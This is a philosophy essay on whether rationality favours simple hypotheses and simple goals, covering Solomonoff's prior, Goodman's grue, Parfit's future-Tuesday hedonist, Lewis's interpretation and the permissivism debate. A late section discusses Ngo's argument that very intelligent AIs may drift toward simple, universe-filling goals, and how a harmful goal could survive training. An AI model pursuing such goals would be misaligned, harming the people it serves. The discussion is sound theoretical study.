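Coherence alone requires a weak preference for short descriptions. For any credence e above zero, at most 1/e mutually exclusive hypotheses can have a credence of e or more, because otherwise their credences would sum to more than 1. At most a thousand, for example, can have a credence of 0.001 or more. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and infinitely many longer ones, so almost all long descriptions must get very little credence, and beyond some length every description has a credence below e.

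Every coherent person meets this requirement, including the counterinductivist, so violating it can't be what is wrong with him. It doesn't constrain the order of credences within any finite set of hypotheses. Someone could meet it while giving steadily rising credences to the first trillion descriptions, or a credence of 0.99 to the law on which the sun doesn't rise on 1 June 2040. If we shuffled a person's credences among the hypotheses at random, they would still meet it.

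The argument also works if we order the hypotheses by something other than length. However we number them, those far enough down the list must have small credences. Coherence therefore favours short descriptions only in the sense that it favours the early entries in any infinite list.

### Bigfoot and grue

Solomonoff's prior is much more specific, because it sets the odds between any two programs. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Some strange universal machine has Bigfoot built into its language, so a very short program gives the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room. The friend could use that machine and say he was following Solomonoff.

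The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made the same point about ordinary language in 1955. An object is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has yet. It is bleen if it is blue and someone has already observed it, or green and nobody has yet. Every emerald anyone has seen fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all are grue.

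| Hypothesis | Language | Emeralds observed so far | Emeralds not yet observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | English | green | green |
| All emeralds are green | Grue and bleen | grue | bleen |
| All emeralds are grue | English | green | blue |
| All emeralds are grue | Grue and bleen | grue | grue |

The second hypothesis seems more complicated in English because it has to mention a change, but for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", the first hypothesis is the one that has to mention a change. Neth makes the same point about programs. A program that prints zeros for ever is shorter in an ordinary language than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but it is longer on what he calls a "gruesome" machine. If such a machine also swapped the lengths of our two laws about the sun, the odds would be a billion to one in favour of the sun not rising on 1 June 2040.

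We could allow only simple machines, but then we would have to choose a measure of their simplicity, which raises the same problem. We could also choose a language in which the known laws of physics are short. But that choice relies on what physicists have observed, so it can't explain what anyone should have believed before observing anything. Sterkenburg (2016) reports in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that Solomonoff long looked for an objective machine but eventually accepted that the choice was subjective.

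### The invariance theorem

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. Any universal machine can run a program that makes it imitate another. If that program is c bits long, every program of L bits for the second machine has a counterpart of c + L bits for the first. The first machine's prior for any string is therefore at least 2^(−c) times the second's, and c is the same for every string. The same holds in the other direction, perhaps with a different c.

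Suppose c is 1,000 in both directions. Two people who use these machines could then disagree about the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of up to 2^2,000, a number with more than 600 digits. Yet 2,000 observations, each twice as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, would offset this. The theorem also means that each prior gives some credence to everything the other does, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and the two people should expect their predictions to converge.

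Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and has to decide now whether to go next door. The hypotheses with and without Bigfoot make the same predictions about everything that has happened so far, so nothing Matolcsi has seen can change the odds between them.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that the strength of the theorem depends on whether we fix the machines or the string first. If we fix two machines and then let a string grow, the difference in length between their shortest descriptions of it, divided by the length of the string, shrinks to zero. If we fix the string and then choose the machines, the ratio between their priors can be anything. Someone choosing a prior for data they already have is in the second situation.

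Still, restricting people to Solomonoff's priors would exclude the upside-down version of Laplace's rule, which coherence allows. Every universal machine has a program that prints only reds, so anyone using one of these priors gives some credence to an endless run of reds and would come to expect red if the run went on long enough. The choice of machine can delay this for as long as we like but can't prevent it.

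### Solomonoff's error bound

This definition of simplicity gives no reason to think that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Some writers think that Solomonoff also supplied the reason. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* credits him with a "perfect" theory of induction. The main evidence is a theorem he proved in 1978, which limits the total expected error of his method.

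The idea is easiest to see when the true law is deterministic. Suppose its program is 100 bits long. The program predicts every event correctly, so the prior probability of the whole history is at least 2^(−100), however long that history is. This probability is also the product of the credences that someone using the prior gave to each event just before it happened. Each credence of one half or less at least halves the product, so they can have given the actual event such a low credence at most 100 times.

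The proof of this guarantee doesn't depend on programs being short. Anyone who gives the true law a credence of 2^(−100), for whatever reason, has the same guarantee. If the sun won't rise on 1 June 2040, someone who began with a credence of one half in that law will make at most one such mistake, while someone who uses Solomonoff's prior could make as many as 130. A preference for short programs gives the better guarantee only if the true law has a short program.

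In his 2016 paper, Sterkenburg finds this argument for Occam's razor in the literature: Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity, and they are reliable in essentially every case, so predictors that favour simplicity are reliable. He objects that "essentially every case" means every case in which the data come from a process that a computer can at least approximate. Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that spread their credence over all such processes, using weights that a computer can also approximate. Choosing a machine is the same as choosing the weights. Any Bayesian who spreads credence over a list of hypotheses will converge to the truth if the truth is on the list. The argument therefore assumes that the world is computable, and shows only that predictors that share this assumption will be reliable if it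 is true.

Sterkenburg seems to be right that the argument is circular. Computability is an assumption, though a defender can say that it is a much weaker one than most scientists make. In an example that Matolcsi takes from Wei Dai, a trustworthy alien civilization tells us that it has a device that can answer questions no computer could. Solomonoff's prior gives no credence to worlds with such a device, so someone with this prior could never come to believe the aliens, whatever they demonstrated.

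Bickel (2020), in *An Explanatory Rationale for Priors Sharpened Into Occam's Razors*, defends simplicity without appealing to computation. He argues that more complicated distributions of data, as measured by their entropy, should have lower priors to the extent that they take more coincidences to produce. This explains why a simple hypothesis might deserve more credence, but it assumes that coincidences are rare.

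### Priors that a computer could use

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because the calculation depends on which programs will eventually print a given string. No general method can determine whether a program that has run for a year without printing anything will ever print something. Solomonoff accepted this and called his prior a "gold standard" that practical methods can approximate, for example by giving up on each program after a fixed number of steps.

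Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the reply about machines, using a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prior that a computer can calculate, we can build a string one digit at a time. Each digit is 1 if the prior's credence that it will be 1 is below one half, and 0 otherwise. A computer can generate this string, since it can calculate the prior. But the prior never gives the correct digit a credence above one half, so it gives the whole endless string a credence of zero.

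For the flat prior, which always gives both digits a credence of one half, the string is an endless row of zeros. Other computable priors give this string plenty of credence but have their own blind spots. The condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem can then fail. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart showing that, when it does, at least one of the two people must give some credence to the possibility that shared evidence will drive them towards complete disagreement. So convergence is guaranteed only for priors that nobody can calculate.

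Someone could say that their real prior is Solomonoff's and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such a prior. This seems right if having a prior means being disposed to choose in certain ways, because a brain presumably makes its choices by a process that a computer could imitate. Another option is to accept only approximations that rule out the same computable patterns. These would converge, but everyone who used them would have ruled out those patterns before seeing any data.

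The advice to approximate Solomonoff's method of prediction also excludes very little. Sterkenburg points out that any prediction method a computer can carry out approximates Solomonoff's under some choice of universal machine and time limit. A preference for simplicity can't lead us to a simple method that learns everything, either. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concludes that very powerful computable predictors must be complex.

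### Working back from convergence

Lin's method of working back from posteriors to priors doesn't need a definition of simplicity. He applies it to what people should believe after seeing an enormous amount of evidence. Suppose someone wants to know whether all ravens are black, and takes it for granted that a raven of another colour would turn up eventually if there were any. Lin requires their credence in the true answer to approach 1 as they see more ravens, whichever answer is true. Let p* be their prior that all ravens are black, and pₙ their prior that the *n*th raven they see will be the first of another colour. After *n* black ravens, their credence that all ravens are black is

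p* / (1 − p₁ − p₂ − … − pₙ)

This approaches 1 only if p* is above zero and p*, p₁, p₂ and the rest sum to 1. Lin's rule therefore forbids the credences of the humble observer in Elga's example, who stays at one half forever.

The rule has more implications for simplicity when we want to find the curve behind some noisy measurements without assuming a particular shape, such as a straight line. We can approximate any such curve with a staircase. Let M₀ contain the flat lines, M₁ the staircases with two steps of equal width, M₂ those with four, and so on, doubling the number of steps each time. With enough steps, a staircase can fit any set of measurements as closely as we like, including the noise.

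Lin cites a theorem that Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1998. Suppose a person's prior is countably additive and gives some credence to every region within each of these models, and their posterior will very probably concentrate around the true curve, whatever it is, as measurements accumulate. Then their prior for M_k must shrink faster than 1/2^k as k increases, and even faster than 1/k!. When k is 10, 1/2^k is about one in a thousand and 1/k! is about one in 3.6 million. Coherence alone would let the prior shrink as slowly as 1/k². Lin adds that objective Bayesians, who want priors as flat as possible, should want it to shrink as slowly as it can, which is the opposite of what Occam's razor recommends.

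A common objection to rules about convergence is that we will all be dead in the long run. Lin replies that he is describing an imaginary case, as philosophers do when they ask what a brain in a vat would be justified in believing, and is not asking anyone to care about the distant future. Plausibly, someone who had seen a vast number of ravens, all black, should be confident that all ravens are black. Conditionalization then connects this judgment to the prior the person has today.

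A subjective Bayesian could also object that people who already have a prior can't change it to satisfy Lin's rule without violating conditionalization. Lin answers that this objection applies equally to almost every other proposed rule for priors. He thinks such rules describe an ideal and give no guidance on which of them to break when a person has already fallen short of it. Even de Finetti and Savage thought that people who come up with a new hypothesis should redistribute their credences as if they had considered it from the start.

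These replies are reasonable, but the rule doesn't require anyone to prefer the simpler of two particular hypotheses. Suppose someone whose prior satisfies it multiplies their credence in M₂₀, whose staircases have about a million steps, by a number large enough to make it the model they find most probable, then rescales all their credences to sum to 1. The number is fixed, so enough measurements will outweigh it and the posterior will still converge. Lin's rule controls how fast credence must fall as models become more and more complex, but like the requirement that credences sum to 1, it doesn't settle how to rank the models in any finite set. It also gives no reason to prefer an ordinary machine to one with Bigfoot built in, because in a computable world both priors eventually lead to the right predictions.

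## Whether values have a counterpart to the simplicity prior

Goals, like hypotheses, have descriptions of different lengths. "Avoid pain" is shorter than "avoid pain, except on future Tuesdays". Someone who says simplicity matters for goals could mean that people with simpler goals are more rational, that we should presume simpler goals when we interpret what people do, or that intelligent agents tend to end up with simple goals. None of these claims implies the others. For example, even if every intelligent agent ended up with a simple goal, there might be nothing wrong with having a complicated one.

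### Pain on a Tuesday

The best-known example of a goal with an odd exception comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984), which describes a hedonist who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. Parfit deliberately gives him no false beliefs. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. Parfit thought him irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.

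Parfit also imagined cruder versions of some common attitudes. Many people care less about a pain the further in the future it is. One of his characters cares equally about the whole of the next year and half as much about everything later. This character would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months over two weeks in eleven months, because at half weight the three weeks count as one and a half. Another character gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of him but won't help those a quarter of a mile further away. Parfit didn't think it irrational to care more about one's own community, but he thought this man irrational, because living just over a mile away is no reason for a stranger to matter less.

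In *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls the hedonist's preference ad hoc and says that it fails to treat like cases alike. This sounds like a complaint that scientists make about theories. If it is irrational to favour a law on which the sun always rises except on 1 June 2040, it may seem equally irrational to have a goal with an exception for Tuesdays.

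But Parfit's judgments don't depend on how long a preference takes to describe. Many people hate the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind other, very similar squeaks. That dislike takes a fairly detailed description, yet Parfit denied that it is irrational. He also imagined someone who wants to suffer great pain in the future, without enjoying it or gaining anything from it. Most people would call this desire irrational, although "seek pain" is as short as "avoid pain". He objects to the hedonist's goal because being on a Tuesday is the wrong kind of feature to care about, not because it makes the goal longer to describe.

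### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

Part of what seems wrong with the hedonist may be that his preferences are inconsistent over time. In Parfit's story, he cares about pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he would pay a dollar to replace a mild operation on Wednesday with an agonizing one on Tuesday. Early on Tuesday he would pay another dollar to switch back. He would end up with the original operation and two dollars less, like the person who kept exchanging tea and coffee.

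Street, who defended the hedonist in a 2009 paper, therefore considered a man called Indy who is indifferent to Tuesday pain whether he is anticipating it on Monday, feeling it on Tuesday or remembering it on Wednesday. Because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. Street argued that Indy isn't obviously irrational. The philosopher Walden quotes her general view that an agent's reasons depend on "contingently given, evaluative starting points". If a person can coherently not care about pain on Tuesdays, then on this view that person has no reason to avoid it.

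Chappell replied in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Indy is the wrong example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he would one day notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So pain feels different to him on Tuesdays, and he may be trying to suffer as little as possible. Chappell suggests a test in which a machine will give Indy either intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, the machine will convince him that it is Wednesday, or do whatever else it takes to prevent his usual detachment. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

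This does seem to be the case we should judge, but Chappell's verdict on it is an intuition. Someone who always chooses the machine on Tuesday can have consistent preferences, and Street can say that he is bizarre but has made no mistake.

In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) accepts that people with very strange values can be coherent, but thinks the content of their views is wrong. He proposes that some psychologies simply fit the facts about what there is reason to think and want, and that a fitting psychology might accept induction, reject counterinduction and take pain to be bad. Street had compared realists who trust their own values to people who insist they have won the lottery. Chappell answers that every ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance, but we need not give every coherent set of values the same credence. He finds it far more likely that pain is bad than that it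 is good.

This treats the counterinductivist and the hedonist alike, but it doesn't support a norm of simplicity. "Pain is good" is just as short as "pain is bad", so Chappell must have some reason other than simplicity for giving it less credence.

### Unifying one's desires

*Coherence and Rational Desires* (2005) uses Smith's account of deliberation to question the view that ultimate values are beyond rational criticism. Smith asks us to take the desires that we don't derive from anything more general and see whether we could justify them better as a system. Suppose a woman wants her sister, her neighbour and her colleague to be happy, each for their own sake. A general desire for people to be happy would explain all three desires and give her a new concern for strangers. Smith thought acquiring this general desire could make her desires more rational, much as a general theory can make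 a collection of beliefs more reasonable.

Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, objects that rational deliberation doesn't require systematizing one's desires. The woman might think it over and decide that she just cares about those three people. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his own *The Moral Problem* gave the wrong account of how we can use reasoning to criticize desires for things in themselves, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

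Even if rationality did require unity, that wouldn't determine which way the hedonist should change. There are 128 sets of days of the week whose pains a person might care about, and only two involve no exceptions: all seven days and none. The hedonist could start caring about pain on future Tuesdays or stop caring about future pain altogether. Smith could answer that the hedonist should make the smaller change, since he already cares about the other six days. But by the same standard, a man who cared only about pain on Tuesdays should stop caring about pain altogether.

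### Complicated people

A norm favoring simple values would also count against nearly everyone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued that human values are complex. A man whose only aim is to count grains of sand has a much simpler goal than a typical person, who might care about friends, children, knowledge, fairness and music, and about having a life with some of each.

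A defender could reply that simplicity matters only when other things are equal. Scientists reject the very simple theory that nothing exists because it doesn't fit the data, and a person's present desires might play the same role as the data. One idea is that people with several competing desires should choose the relative weights that make their overall goal as simple as possible. But an easy way to simplify the goal is to give one desire all the weight, so someone who loved their family, music and the truth would have to give up two of the three.

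If instead the norm protected every desire a person already has, it would also protect the hedonist's indifference. To criticize him without criticizing everyone else, we need to distinguish an arbitrary complication from an ordinary one. Length alone doesn't distinguish them, since a love of music may take far more words to describe than an exception for Tuesdays.

### Working out what someone wants

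Simplicity might still help us interpret other people. Many combinations of belief and desire can fit their choices, and Lewis (1983) argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* that this would be true even if we knew what they would do after every possible stream of evidence.

In his simplified picture, an interpretation consists of two functions. C gives each possible world a credence and represents how the person forms beliefs from evidence. V gives each world a value and represents the person's basic values. After evidence E, the person's credences are C conditional on E, and the person values each act at the average of V, weighted by those credences. C and V fit the person if, whatever the evidence, the person would choose an act whose value on this calculation is at least as high as that of any alternative.

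Lewis called two worlds equivalent if the person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Equivalent worlds can still differ in things the person never observes. Suppose a woman sends money to people abroad and never learns what happens to it. The table shows two interpretations of her gift.

| What happens after she gives | Sensible interpretation | Perverse interpretation |
|---|---|---|
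| The strangers do well | Credence 0.9, value 10 | Credence 0.1, value 0 |
| The strangers suffer | Credence 0.1, value 0 | Credence 0.9, value 10 |
| Expected value of giving | 9 | 9 |

On the perverse interpretation, she is nearly certain that her money hurts people, and she wants it to. The mistake about her values compensates for the mistake about her beliefs, so both interpretations fit her behaviour equally well. In general, the fit stays the same however we swap the credences and values of equivalent worlds. Watching her for longer wouldn't show which interpretation is right, because she sees and does the same things in both worlds.

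Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, by which we should prefer interpretations that give people attitudes we would think reasonable for someone who has lived their life. He applied it to both "inductive biases and basic values". We should presume that people tend to believe things are green rather than grue, and that they have a basic desire for a long life, rather than for a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, if they were, for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. He thought the rejected option in each case involves a less natural property, one whose instances have less in common.

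Lewis applied a single standard to beliefs and desires, but he still allowed that people can want strange things. He discussed "quaddition", which is the same as addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 whenever one of the numbers is too large. People could intend to quadd, but we should take them to be adding unless they say or think something that doesn't fit that interpretation. In the same way, a man who kept booking operations on Tuesdays and explaining why could overcome the presumption that he has ordinary desires. Lewis thought naturalness was part of what makes something the content of a thought at all. He didn't regard this as a discovery about human psychology.

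Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters to Lewis's theory of meaning only because it matters to his theory of rationality. Weatherson thinks it is more charitable to interpret someone as believing that emeralds are green than that they are grue, because the first belief takes less evidence to hold rationally. If he is right, we can't use Lewis's principle to show that natural desires are more rational, because the principle already assumes that they are. His point about evidence also doesn't carry over to basic desires, since nobody needs evidence to want a long life. Weatherson adds that the properties best suited to induction may not be the most natural ones in metaphysics. For example, people rightly generalize about colours, although colours have no central place in the laws of nature. The properties best suited to desire, if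 there are any, might differ from both.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity can't replace charity. They describe a person as a set of goals and a planner that turns those goals into behaviour. Even if we knew exactly how someone would act in every situation, several descriptions would fit. The person might be perfectly rational and want only to do, at each moment, exactly what they do. They might have no goals and follow fixed rules. Or they might want the opposite of what we think, but fail to get it in a way that produces the same behaviour. In any reasonable programming language, the first two descriptions are about as short as any that fit. The sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify all the person's biases. The third reverses the goals and planner of the sensible description, which leaves the length almost unchanged. A simplicity prior would therefore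 favour the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what people want and how they reason that we can't get from observation alone.

### Whether intelligent agents acquire simple goals

Richard Ngo has argued that AIs will represent the world in a more compressed way as they become more intelligent, and that the pressure to compress will affect their goals as well as their beliefs. He thinks the simplest goals are ones like filling the universe with copies of some tiny pattern. If the pressure continued, very intelligent AIs might come to have goals like this.

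One reader objected that a better theory of the world changes how an agent describes its goal but not the goal itself. People who wanted water still wanted it after chemists discovered its composition. Ngo answered that he doesn't think beliefs and goals are cleanly separate. In humans, having a goal often seems much like having a deep-rooted belief that achieving it would be good, and he finds that his own mind tries to simplify both. Another reader pointed out that intelligent creatures also represent more things. A dog seems to have more complicated goals than a single-celled organism, and a great mathematician may want to prove a theorem that most people couldn't understand. So the full set of goals might take longer to describe even if the description of each goal gets shorter.

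The second objection seems stronger, because it casts doubt on Ngo's conclusion even if there is pressure to compress. Ngo considers his prediction compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is about the goals an intelligent agent could have, not the ones it is likely to have.

Giving simpler goals a higher probability isn't enough to make the prediction precise, because the result depends on which universal machine we choose. Suppose training an AI eliminates every goal that fails some test, but at least one harmful goal passes. We can build a machine that prints this goal unless its program begins with ten ones, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is still universal, since it can run any program after those ten ones. But a random program will print the harmful goal with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−10), or about 0.999, and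 eliminating the goals that fail the test can't lower that probability. If we instead build the machine around a harmless goal that also passes, the harmful one has a probability below 0.001. So unless we restrict the choice of machine, we can't put a useful limit on the probability of a harmful goal.

Someone making a prediction can try to find out which machine is relevant. Brains and neural networks learn some patterns more easily than others, and experiments can help show which ones. Such experiments don't help anyone criticize the hedonist, because his brain may represent the Tuesday exception very easily.

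### Credences sum to 1, but utilities don't

Coherent priors must weakly favor short descriptions, but only because credences have to sum to 1. Utilities have no fixed total, so the same argument doesn't apply to them. A stamp collector could assign a utility of 10 to every possible world that contains a stamp, even though there are infinitely many such worlds and most of them take a very long time to describe.

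Nesov's version of Jeffrey's theory comes a little closer to giving values a counterpart to the simplicity prior, because it scales the products of probability and utility so that they sum to 1. Almost every world must then have a very small product. But a world's product can be small because the world is improbable, so its utility can still be as high as we like.

The nearest counterpart to the limit on credences is probably a limit on how good or bad an outcome can be. Savage's full set of axioms implies such a limit. Without this limit, a lottery could give a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. A half chance of playing this lottery, and otherwise getting nothing, also has infinite expected utility, so the theory couldn't represent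 someone who sensibly preferred the whole lottery to a half chance of it.

Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the utility of a world is the sum of the values of the separate goods in it, and that all these goods could exist together. Then, by the same arithmetic as for credences, at most a thousand goods can be worth 0.001 or more, and almost all goods with long descriptions must be worth very little.

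However, coherence doesn't require anyone to add up goods in this way. Someone could give a world with n good things a utility of 1 − 2^(−n), whatever those things are. One good thing is then worth 1/2, a second adds 1/4 and a third adds 1/8, so the total never exceeds 1. This person values infinitely many kinds of things equally and doesn't favour the ones with short descriptions. But a prior can't give infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses the same credence above zero.

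### A word for the exception

The choice of language causes the same trouble for goals as for beliefs. Let "dain" mean any pain that isn't on a future Tuesday. In a language with this word, the hedonist's goal is "avoid dain", while everyone else's is "avoid dain, and also pain on future Tuesdays". The hedonist has the shorter goal, just as "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter hypothesis for people who grew up with the word "grue".

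Lewis could reply that different pains have more in common than different instances of dain. This seems right, and a similar point is a good reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Chappell needs something like this reply too, since the hedonist can say that he treats all dain alike. We can criticize both grue and dain if there are facts about which things are really alike, and otherwise we have the same problem with both.

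The difference is that evidence can refute the hypothesis. Someone who expects unobserved emeralds to be blue will have to give up that hypothesis when a new emerald turns out to be green. They might switch to a hypothesis that puts the change later, but more green emeralds could refute that too. The goal of avoiding dain doesn't predict anything, so nothing that happens on a Tuesday could refute it.

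Parfit's hedonist already knows on Monday that he will hate the pain once Tuesday comes. Hating it can give him evidence about his goal only if he is trying to avoid whatever is really bad and isn't sure whether this includes pain on Tuesdays. Suppose he thinks he is twice as likely to hate such pain if it is really bad as if it isn't, and treats each Tuesday as independent evidence. Hating the pain on fifty-two Tuesdays would then multiply the odds that it is bad by 2^52, enough to overcome a prior based on a language in which that view takes 50 more bits to state. But if he thinks his nerves would make him hate the pain whether or not it was really bad, no number of painful Tuesdays would change the odds.

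### What mistake a simpler goal would prevent

In science, simple theories often predict better because complicated ones fit random errors in the data. Suppose someone weighs a stone once a day for a week on scales with an average squared error of 1. If they make a separate estimate for each day, each estimate has an expected squared error of 1. If they assume the weight never changes and average the seven readings, the expected squared error falls to 1/7, provided the errors are independent and average out to zero. The simpler assumption helps because the stone has a weight and that weight is the same every day.

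If the hedonist's concerns measured how bad pain is, his indifference to pain on Tuesdays would look like an error, and he would have a reason to correct it. If they don't measure anything, changing them wouldn't make them more accurate. He would suffer less over his lifetime, but the suffering he avoided would be on Tuesdays, and he doesn't care about that in advance.

Simple goals can have practical advantages. They are easier to remember, explain and act on. The hedonist, with his more complicated goal, has to check a calendar before he books an operation. But he can weigh this inconvenience against everything else he wants, and he may find it minor.

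People can also be wrong about what they want. Someone who has turned down three party invitations, all for Tuesdays, may wonder whether they dislike all parties or only those on Tuesdays. A preference for simplicity might help them guess correctly, but the mistake it prevents is a false belief about themselves. If they dislike only Tuesday parties, the simpler guess is wrong, and we can't infer from that whether they ought to dislike other parties.

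If some things are valuable whatever anyone wants, as realists believe, simpler goals could bring people closer to the truth about value, but only if that truth is simple. Sterkenburg found a similar assumption in the argument for Solomonoff's prior, which favours simplicity only if the world is computable. What is valuable may be as complicated as what people actually value, in which case a preference for simple goals would lead people away from it. Scientists who adopt too simple a theory can discover the mistake when its predictions fail, but someone who gave up friendship to care only about pleasure might never notice theirs.

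## What can be inferred from beliefs to goals and back

Caligula, who wants only to make other people suffer, can be as coherent as anyone. So can a counterinductivist, who expects the sun not to rise because it always has. Some people are sure that Caligula makes no mistake in reasoning, and conclude that the counterinductivist makes none either. Others are sure that the counterinductivist is irrational, and conclude that Caligula may be too. Both inferences assume that the same rational standards apply to priors and goals. People who reject this assumption usually say that only beliefs aim at the truth, or that a bad prior stops people from getting what they want.

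### If coherence is all that rationality requires

The permissive argument has two premises.

1. Rationality requires only that people have coherent credences and preferences and conditionalize on what they learn.
2. A counterinductive prior can be coherent, and so can Caligula's goal.
3. So the counterinductivist and Caligula can both be fully rational.

Hardly anyone accepts the first premise for beliefs. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, knew of no philosopher who had defended the premise in print. Even Ramsey thought that anyone who knows only that one of eight names begins with A should have a credence of 1/8 that any given name does. The usual objection is that someone who knows nothing about a coin but is 99% confident that it will land heads is coherent but irrational.

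De Canson replies that this depends on what makes a credence justified. Bayesians usually ask which credence it would be best to have, given that credences represent the world and guide action. She asks instead which credence is supported by a person's means of inquiry, such as observation and reasoning. Neither observation nor reasoning settles how the coin will land, so on her account a credence of 0.99 is no less justified than one of 0.5.

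We can extend de Canson's defence to goals. If Hume was right that observation and reasoning don't supply ends, they support Caligula's goal no less than anyone else's. But de Canson accepts that, on her account, nobody is justified in being confident that bread will go on nourishing people. She holds that odd priors are no worse supported than ordinary ones because ordinary ones have no support either. Extending her defence to goals implies that kindness has no support either.

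The first premise has an implausible consequence for beliefs. Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *Truth-conduciveness and rational priors* (2008) that on some priors, all our evidence about the 2008 US presidential election strongly suggests that John McCain won. Anyone who accepts the premise has to say that a person who reads the newspapers and draws this conclusion may be as rational as anyone else. It would be more plausible to accept the premise for goals and reject it for beliefs, but then we couldn't use it to argue from one to the other.

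### Whether evidence fixes one rational credence

One can reject this premise without thinking that only one prior is rational. *Impermissive Bayesianism* describes a range of views, from allowing every coherent prior to allowing exactly one. Roger White defends Uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence makes only one attitude towards a given proposition rational. Kelly argues against White in *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, as does Schoenfield (2014) in *Permission to Believe*.

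Schoenfield borrows Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who have studied the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. A defender of Uniqueness could say that no two people ever have exactly the same evidence, since they have led different lives. Schoenfield answers that if knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio could be relevant to dinosaurs, we could no longer say that palaeontologists have more relevant evidence than philosophers do. She also finds Uniqueness implausibly exact, because it implies that believing all ravens are black becomes rational after seeing some specific number of black ravens, perhaps 28, but isn't rational after seeing one fewer.

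White argues that permissive views make belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She has two pills, one that would make her believe he is guilty and one that would make her believe he is innocent. If both beliefs would be rational, White asks, why should she study the evidence instead of taking a pill at random?

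Schoenfield replies that the juror has standards for weighing evidence, and that having them includes thinking they tend to lead to the truth. Suppose her standards lead to a credence of 0.9 in guilt, while other rational standards lead to 0.1. By her own standards, a credence of 0.9 has an expected squared error of 0.09, while a random choice between 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected squared error of 0.41. A pill that changed her standards would be no more attractive, because she doesn't now expect the new standards to be as accurate as her current ones. She can't justify her standards without relying on them, but neither can a defender of Uniqueness who thinks only one set of standards is rational.

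This explains why the juror won't regard her own belief as arbitrary. But the counterinductivist can say the same about his standards, since someone with coherent credences usually expects them to be more accurate than any alternative. To rule him out, Schoenfield needs limits on which standards are rational. She suggests that there are general principles about which considerations support which hypotheses, but that they are too loose to fix a single credence. That seems a reasonable middle position, though she still has to say what the principles are.

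White's charge would trouble few people if it were made about goals. Suppose a woman could take a pill that would make her love chess for its own sake, or another that would do the same for painting. If both appeal to her equally, she might toss a coin, and nobody would tell her to study the evidence first. The juror's pill seems wrong because studying the evidence gives the juror a better chance of reaching the truth. The woman has no similar alternative, unless there is a fact about which of the two it is correct to love.

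Some pills that change goals are alarming, such as the one Yudkowsky imagines that would make Gandhi want to kill people. But Gandhi, like the patient who considered visiting the hypnotist, can decide based on what he wants now. He can refuse the pill without thinking that the new goal would be arbitrary.

A more recent objection to permissivism also seems to apply only to beliefs. Suppose any credence from 0.4 to 0.6 is rational, but a person isn't sure exactly where the limits are. A credence of 0.5 is then safer than 0.6, which might be just outside them. Ginger Schultheis argued in 2018 that permissivists must therefore allow credences that are worse than available alternatives. Bradley replies in *Uniqueness and Modesty* (2021) that this depends on whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational. Either way, few people would think that someone who loves chess passionately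 should love it more moderately to be safe.

In a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggested that on some views the two sides come dangerously close to disagreeing only about words. Similarly, two people might agree that the counterinductivist is coherent and will forecast badly, but still argue about whether to call him irrational.

### From the counterinductivist to Caligula

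The restrictive argument starts from the judgment that he is.

1. The counterinductivist is coherent.
2. He is irrational.
3. So rationality requires more than coherence.
4. So someone with coherent but odd ends may be irrational too.

The third line follows from the first two. It defeats one defence of Caligula, that he must be rational because he is coherent. But it gives no reason to think that he is irrational, since whatever rationality requires beyond coherence might apply only to beliefs. To reach that conclusion from the third line, we need a connection between norms for belief and norms for ends.

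In his 2007 book *The Normative Web*, the philosopher Terence Cuneo argues from epistemic facts, such as the fact that a belief is justified, to moral facts. James Lenman sets out the core argument in a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts either. But there are epistemic facts, so there are moral facts too. Cuneo adds that if there are moral facts, moral realism is true.

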